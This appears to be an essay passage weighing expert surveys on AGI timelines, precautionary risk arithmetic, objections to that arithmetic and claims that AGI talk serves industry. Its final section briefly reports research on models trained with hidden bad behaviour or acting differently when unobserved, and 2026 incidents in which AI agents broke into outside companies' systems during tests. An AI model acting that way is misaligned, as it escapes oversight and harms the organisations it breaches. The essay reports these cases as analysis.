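AI Impacts, a research project, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them answered in 2023. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel's report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May 2026, along with superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments), and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

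| Poll | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | When will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | When will machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AAAI, 2025 | How likely is it that scaling up current AI approaches will produce AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
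| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Will most of the panel agree, before 2100, that AGI exists? | Median chance of 80% |

The first two answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it is 69 years later. Perhaps people think of puzzles and documents when asked about "every task", and of a plumber or a nurse when asked about "every occupation". A writer can make AGI sound close by quoting 2047 or distant by quoting 2116, both from the same survey.

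A subtler change in wording also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. Carlsmith notes that in an earlier survey, researchers' median chance of machines doing every task by 2066 was either more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording. For full automation of labour, the figures were 3% and 10%. He doesn't think the exact numbers deserve much weight.

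In its questions, AI Impacts told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider whether machines could do the work rather than whether anyone would use them. Its forecasts therefore leave out wars, bans and other events that might stop the research.

Sceptics quote the AAAI result more than any other. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum uses it as evidence against AGI arriving soon, and describes it as showing that about three quarters of experts don't think scaling up large language models will lead to AGI. The survey question was about the broader category of "current AI approaches". More importantly, it covered only present methods, so an expert could call success by scaling "very unlikely" and still expect AGI this century by another route.

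Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, works full-time on making "real AGI" safe, though he expects it to be more than ten years away and not to come from the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question is the closest to the one in dispute, but it is about whether a panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI could exist while the panel still argued over the definition, or the panel could agree too early. The definition was demanding because it required an AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The remaining 20% covers several possibilities, including AGI arriving after 2100, so it isn't the experts' estimate of the chance that AGI is impossible.

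The panel also gave a median date of 2050, and the superforecasters gave 2047. Both dates assume that the agreement comes before 2100, so quoting 2050 without that condition overstates the experts' confidence. If the chance of agreement before 2100 is 80%, and there is a 50% chance that such an agreement comes by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. This figure is approximate because the two medians may not come from the same people.

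AI forecasts have a poor record, so it is unclear how much these numbers should count. In 1960 the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions made before 2015, which found that experts contradicted each other and that their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. Many forecasts, whenever they were made, put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. AI Impacts' date for machines doing every task moved from 2061 in its 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023.

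This record is a good reason to distrust the dates in the polls. The polls are better evidence for the weaker claim that a large share of those who study AI consider AGI a real possibility this century. That's enough for a precautionary argument, which doesn't need a majority of experts to agree. It wouldn't be enough if the experts were all making the same mistake, as Landgrebe and Smith believe they are.

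### The precautionary arithmetic

The precautionary argument multiplies several probabilities. The numbers here are invented to show how it works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI is achievable, a 50% chance that someone builds it this century if so, and a 5% chance that it causes a catastrophe if someone builds it. The risk is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.25%

A sceptic who lowers only the first figure to 1% gets 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 80.

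Whether to spend money on the problem also depends on how much the spending would help. The table assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive and that a billion-dollar research programme would remove one hundredth of the risk. It ignores future generations, whom some safety writers also count.

| Chance that AGI is achievable | Risk of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by the programme | Cost per life |
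|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.25% | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | 0.25% | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 0.025% | 20,000 | $50,000 |

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities it has found save a life for several thousand dollars. With these invented numbers, AI safety research is a better use of money than those charities in the first row, roughly level with them in the second and much worse in the third. The sceptic is therefore right that feasibility matters, but needs to argue for a figure near 1%, because the claim that nobody has proved AGI possible is compatible with all three rows.

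The cost per life saved depends just as much on the programme's effectiveness, which nobody knows. If the research removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, saving each life would cost a hundred times more, and even the figure in the first row would be $100,000.

In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person estimated a 50% chance of AGI in the next hundred years, a 70% chance that it would lead to superintelligence, and a 40% chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, which multiply to 14%. A data scientist replied with about 1%, 99% and 80%, which multiply to 0.8%. She was more pessimistic than he was about both steps after AGI, so her total was lower only because she thought AGI itself was much less likely.

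She doubted that anyone could collect the right training data. An automatic doctor, for example, would need to know how a healthy joint feels when it moves, and nobody records that. The other person replied that human doctors don't start with such a dataset either, but first acquire general intelligence and then learn the task from a few examples. He added that if nobody knows whether researchers will find the right methods in a hundred years, it's overconfident to be 99% sure that they won't. She agreed that general intelligence could make up for missing data, but still doubted that anyone could develop it from text alone.

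### Objections to the precautionary argument

Some people reject this kind of multiplication altogether, because a large enough disaster makes even a tiny probability look important. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. By the same logic, someone could make up a disaster and demand money to prevent it, and we would have to pay if the disaster were terrible enough.

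Byrnes answered a version of this objection on the forum. A sceptic had written that there was "no guarantee" that AI's recent progress wouldn't stall, as it had for long periods before. Byrnes agreed, but called this the wrong threshold. People keep space heaters away from curtains even though a fire isn't guaranteed. Pascal's wager tells people to prepare for a risk because there's a slight chance that it's real. Byrnes thought the sceptic was doing the reverse, refusing to prepare because there was a chance that it wasn't.

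Byrnes argues that ignoring AGI would require extreme confidence, perhaps 95% or more, that it won't arrive within about 30 years, and he doesn't see what could justify that confidence. The neural network that started the current AI boom didn't exist thirteen years before he wrote, and there were no large language models seven years before. Even Davidson's cautious forecast implies somewhat less than 95% confidence that AGI won't arrive by the 2050s.

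This is a strong reply to someone who argues only that progress might stop. It's weaker against someone with a specific argument that AGI is impossible, because they can claim that argument justifies their confidence.

The 1.25% risk in the invented example is similar to one that engineers already guard against. They design some large dams to survive a flood expected once in 10,000 years, which has about a 1% chance of happening in a century. The 0.025% risk is about one-fortieth of that, so someone who accepts the lower figure has to rely more heavily on the size of the disaster to justify precautions, and the comparison with Pascal becomes fairer.

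Another objection is that research done before anyone knows the design of AGI may be useless. A forum commenter compared it to predicting the effects of a drug unlike any known molecule, without being able to make, simulate or test the drug. By his account, researchers would learn more from a year of experiments than from a century of thought. He suggested that six months spent studying advanced robots once they made up 1% of the economy would be worth much more than five years spent studying them now.

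Byrnes replies to this too, arguing that there may be little time between the first clear signs and the finished technology. Researchers might already be working on the method that will lead to AGI, but with so little success that few people have heard of it. By the time it works well enough to attract attention, it could be about two years from surpassing people at everything. The two years are a guess, and Byrnes says his point would hold with a longer estimate. Still, the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores within months shows that AI's abilities at a particular kind of task can change faster than most research programmes.

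Shah and colleagues partly accept the objection. They focus on methods that developers could quickly apply to current systems, and leave the risks of superintelligence for later, when researchers should know more about how its abilities would arise. This approach assumes that AI abilities won't leap suddenly, and if they do, the postponed risks could arrive before the research needed to address them.

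Some early work has also lasted better than the objection implies. Good's detailed proposals from 1965 had little influence on how people now build AI, but his general point that machines might help design better machines has become one of DeepMind's planning assumptions. Early work is probably more useful the less it depends on a particular design.

The remaining objection is that the money could do more good elsewhere. The same commenter listed pandemic preparedness, asteroid defence and cancer research as better uses of a $10 million grant. Supporters of AI safety can reply that societies plan decades ahead in other fields. Byrnes points out that people routinely discuss the climate in 2055 and 2100, and that today's climate would be worse without investments in renewable energy made more than 30 years ago. This answers the complaint that AGI is too far away to matter, but a distant problem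 can deserve some money and still deserve less than malaria. The table above shows how easily the ranking can change, and the inputs are too uncertain to settle it.

The commenter also argued that more drastic precautions need stronger evidence. A rough argument for even a one-in-ten-million risk might justify a small research budget, but Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide, which would need much stronger evidence. This seems right. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence could sensibly support a ban, while someone who puts the risk at 0.025% could sensibly oppose it and still fund some research.

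### The charge that talk of AGI serves those who build it

Several critics think the assumption of AGI is more than an oversight. In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue that it is useful to powerful people. They describe the term as a vague promise of abundance that lets technology companies collect investment and public money while avoiding accountability. As examples of how loosely people use it, they cite Mark Zuckerberg, who said he had no short definition, and a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit.

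They also argue that AGI distracts from social problems. For example, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has suggested that people needn't worry about AI's emissions, because AGI will solve climate change. If AGI turns out to be impossible, the emissions will remain. This is a good reason not to make today's policies depend on AGI, and a cautious AI safety researcher could agree.

Hanna and Bender make no distinction here between people who promise AGI and people who warn about it. They say believers think working on superintelligence is the only worthwhile thing people can do now, which is inaccurate for at least some of the literature. Carlsmith, for instance, says he isn't comparing AI risk with other problems. Hanna and Bender also describe Yudkowsky as willing to bomb a data centre that a superintelligence had taken over. In the article they link to, he proposed air strikes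 as a last resort against data centres that broke an international ban on training powerful AI, a policy unlikely to help the companies that run them.

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (mostlysignssomeportents, 2026), the writer and activist Cory Doctorow says he doesn't think that AI is intelligent or that present techniques will make it so. He calls worrying about intelligent AI a distraction at best and a "cynical marketing ploy" at worst.

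James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, developed the charge in an essay for the magazine *Noema*, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* He observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. In his account, investors fund the companies because AGI seems near, researchers join them because they seem to be where the future is, and governments hold back regulation to protect their own industries. Each of these decisions makes AGI look more inevitable to everyone else. He also argues that debates about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI already affects, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance.

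O'Sullivan's best point is that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. But safety researchers don't need to assume that AGI is inevitable. The case for precaution holds even if the chance of AGI is 50% or 10%, and Yudkowsky and Soares say plainly that nobody should build superintelligence. Calling the prophecy self-fulfilling also assumes that AGI is possible, since money and talent can bring it about only if it is achievable.

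If companies profit when people believe in AGI, their announcements are weak evidence that it's coming, and so are polls that include their employees. But having a motive to make a claim doesn't make it false, and people had the same worries before there was anything to sell. Byrnes mentions that Turing, John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener took the danger seriously, though none of them expected it within a decade. Both sides also make accusations about motive. According to Fisher and Severini, the investor Marc Andreessen says some of those who warn about AI are executives hoping for regulations that would keep out their competitors.

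Fisher and Severini have a more careful complaint, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Political leaders usually defer to AI experts because the technology is hard to understand. But they argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly disagree about three things that aren't technical:

- whether intelligence can exist outside biology
- how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology
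- whether technological progress follows a long-term pattern

Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone an authority on any of these questions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his prediction of superintelligence on a law of accelerating progress that he traces back to the beginning of the universe. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who helped to popularise the idea in 1983, thought it "not important" that nobody could predict the technical process that would lead to superintelligence. Hinton has suggested that optimists and pessimists differ largely in temperament, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

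The strongest form of the sceptic's charge is that when a government accepts a warning about AGI because experts signed it, it also accepts their views on philosophy and history, often without noticing. Fisher and Severini therefore want a wider range of people to count as experts on AI's future. They add that believing in a coming transformation has effects, because countries and companies that expect one will race to achieve it first.

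But they may understate how much technical evidence can contribute. Testing whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game gives direct evidence about what non-biological systems can do, even if it doesn't settle what counts as intelligence. And widening the group of experts wouldn't necessarily favour the sceptics, since Chalmers and Bostrom are philosophers.

### Safety work that doesn't depend on AGI

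Much AI safety research now studies existing systems. Researchers have trained models to have hidden bad behaviour to see whether standard safety training removes it, and have tested whether models behave differently when the situation suggests that nobody is watching. The findings apply to these models whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

So do investigations of real incidents. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR later investigated how the agents had communicated and why they had done it. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. The companies needed to know what had gone wrong and how to prevent it.

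In 2021 Carlsmith thought that weaker systems might cause a series of increasingly serious failures before any catastrophe, and these could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. If he was right, studying present failures is also one of the best ways to prepare for more capable systems. A sceptic about AGI can accept this work and object only when researchers claim that its results will carry over to AGI. That claim assumes that AGI is possible and that it will resemble the systems they tested.
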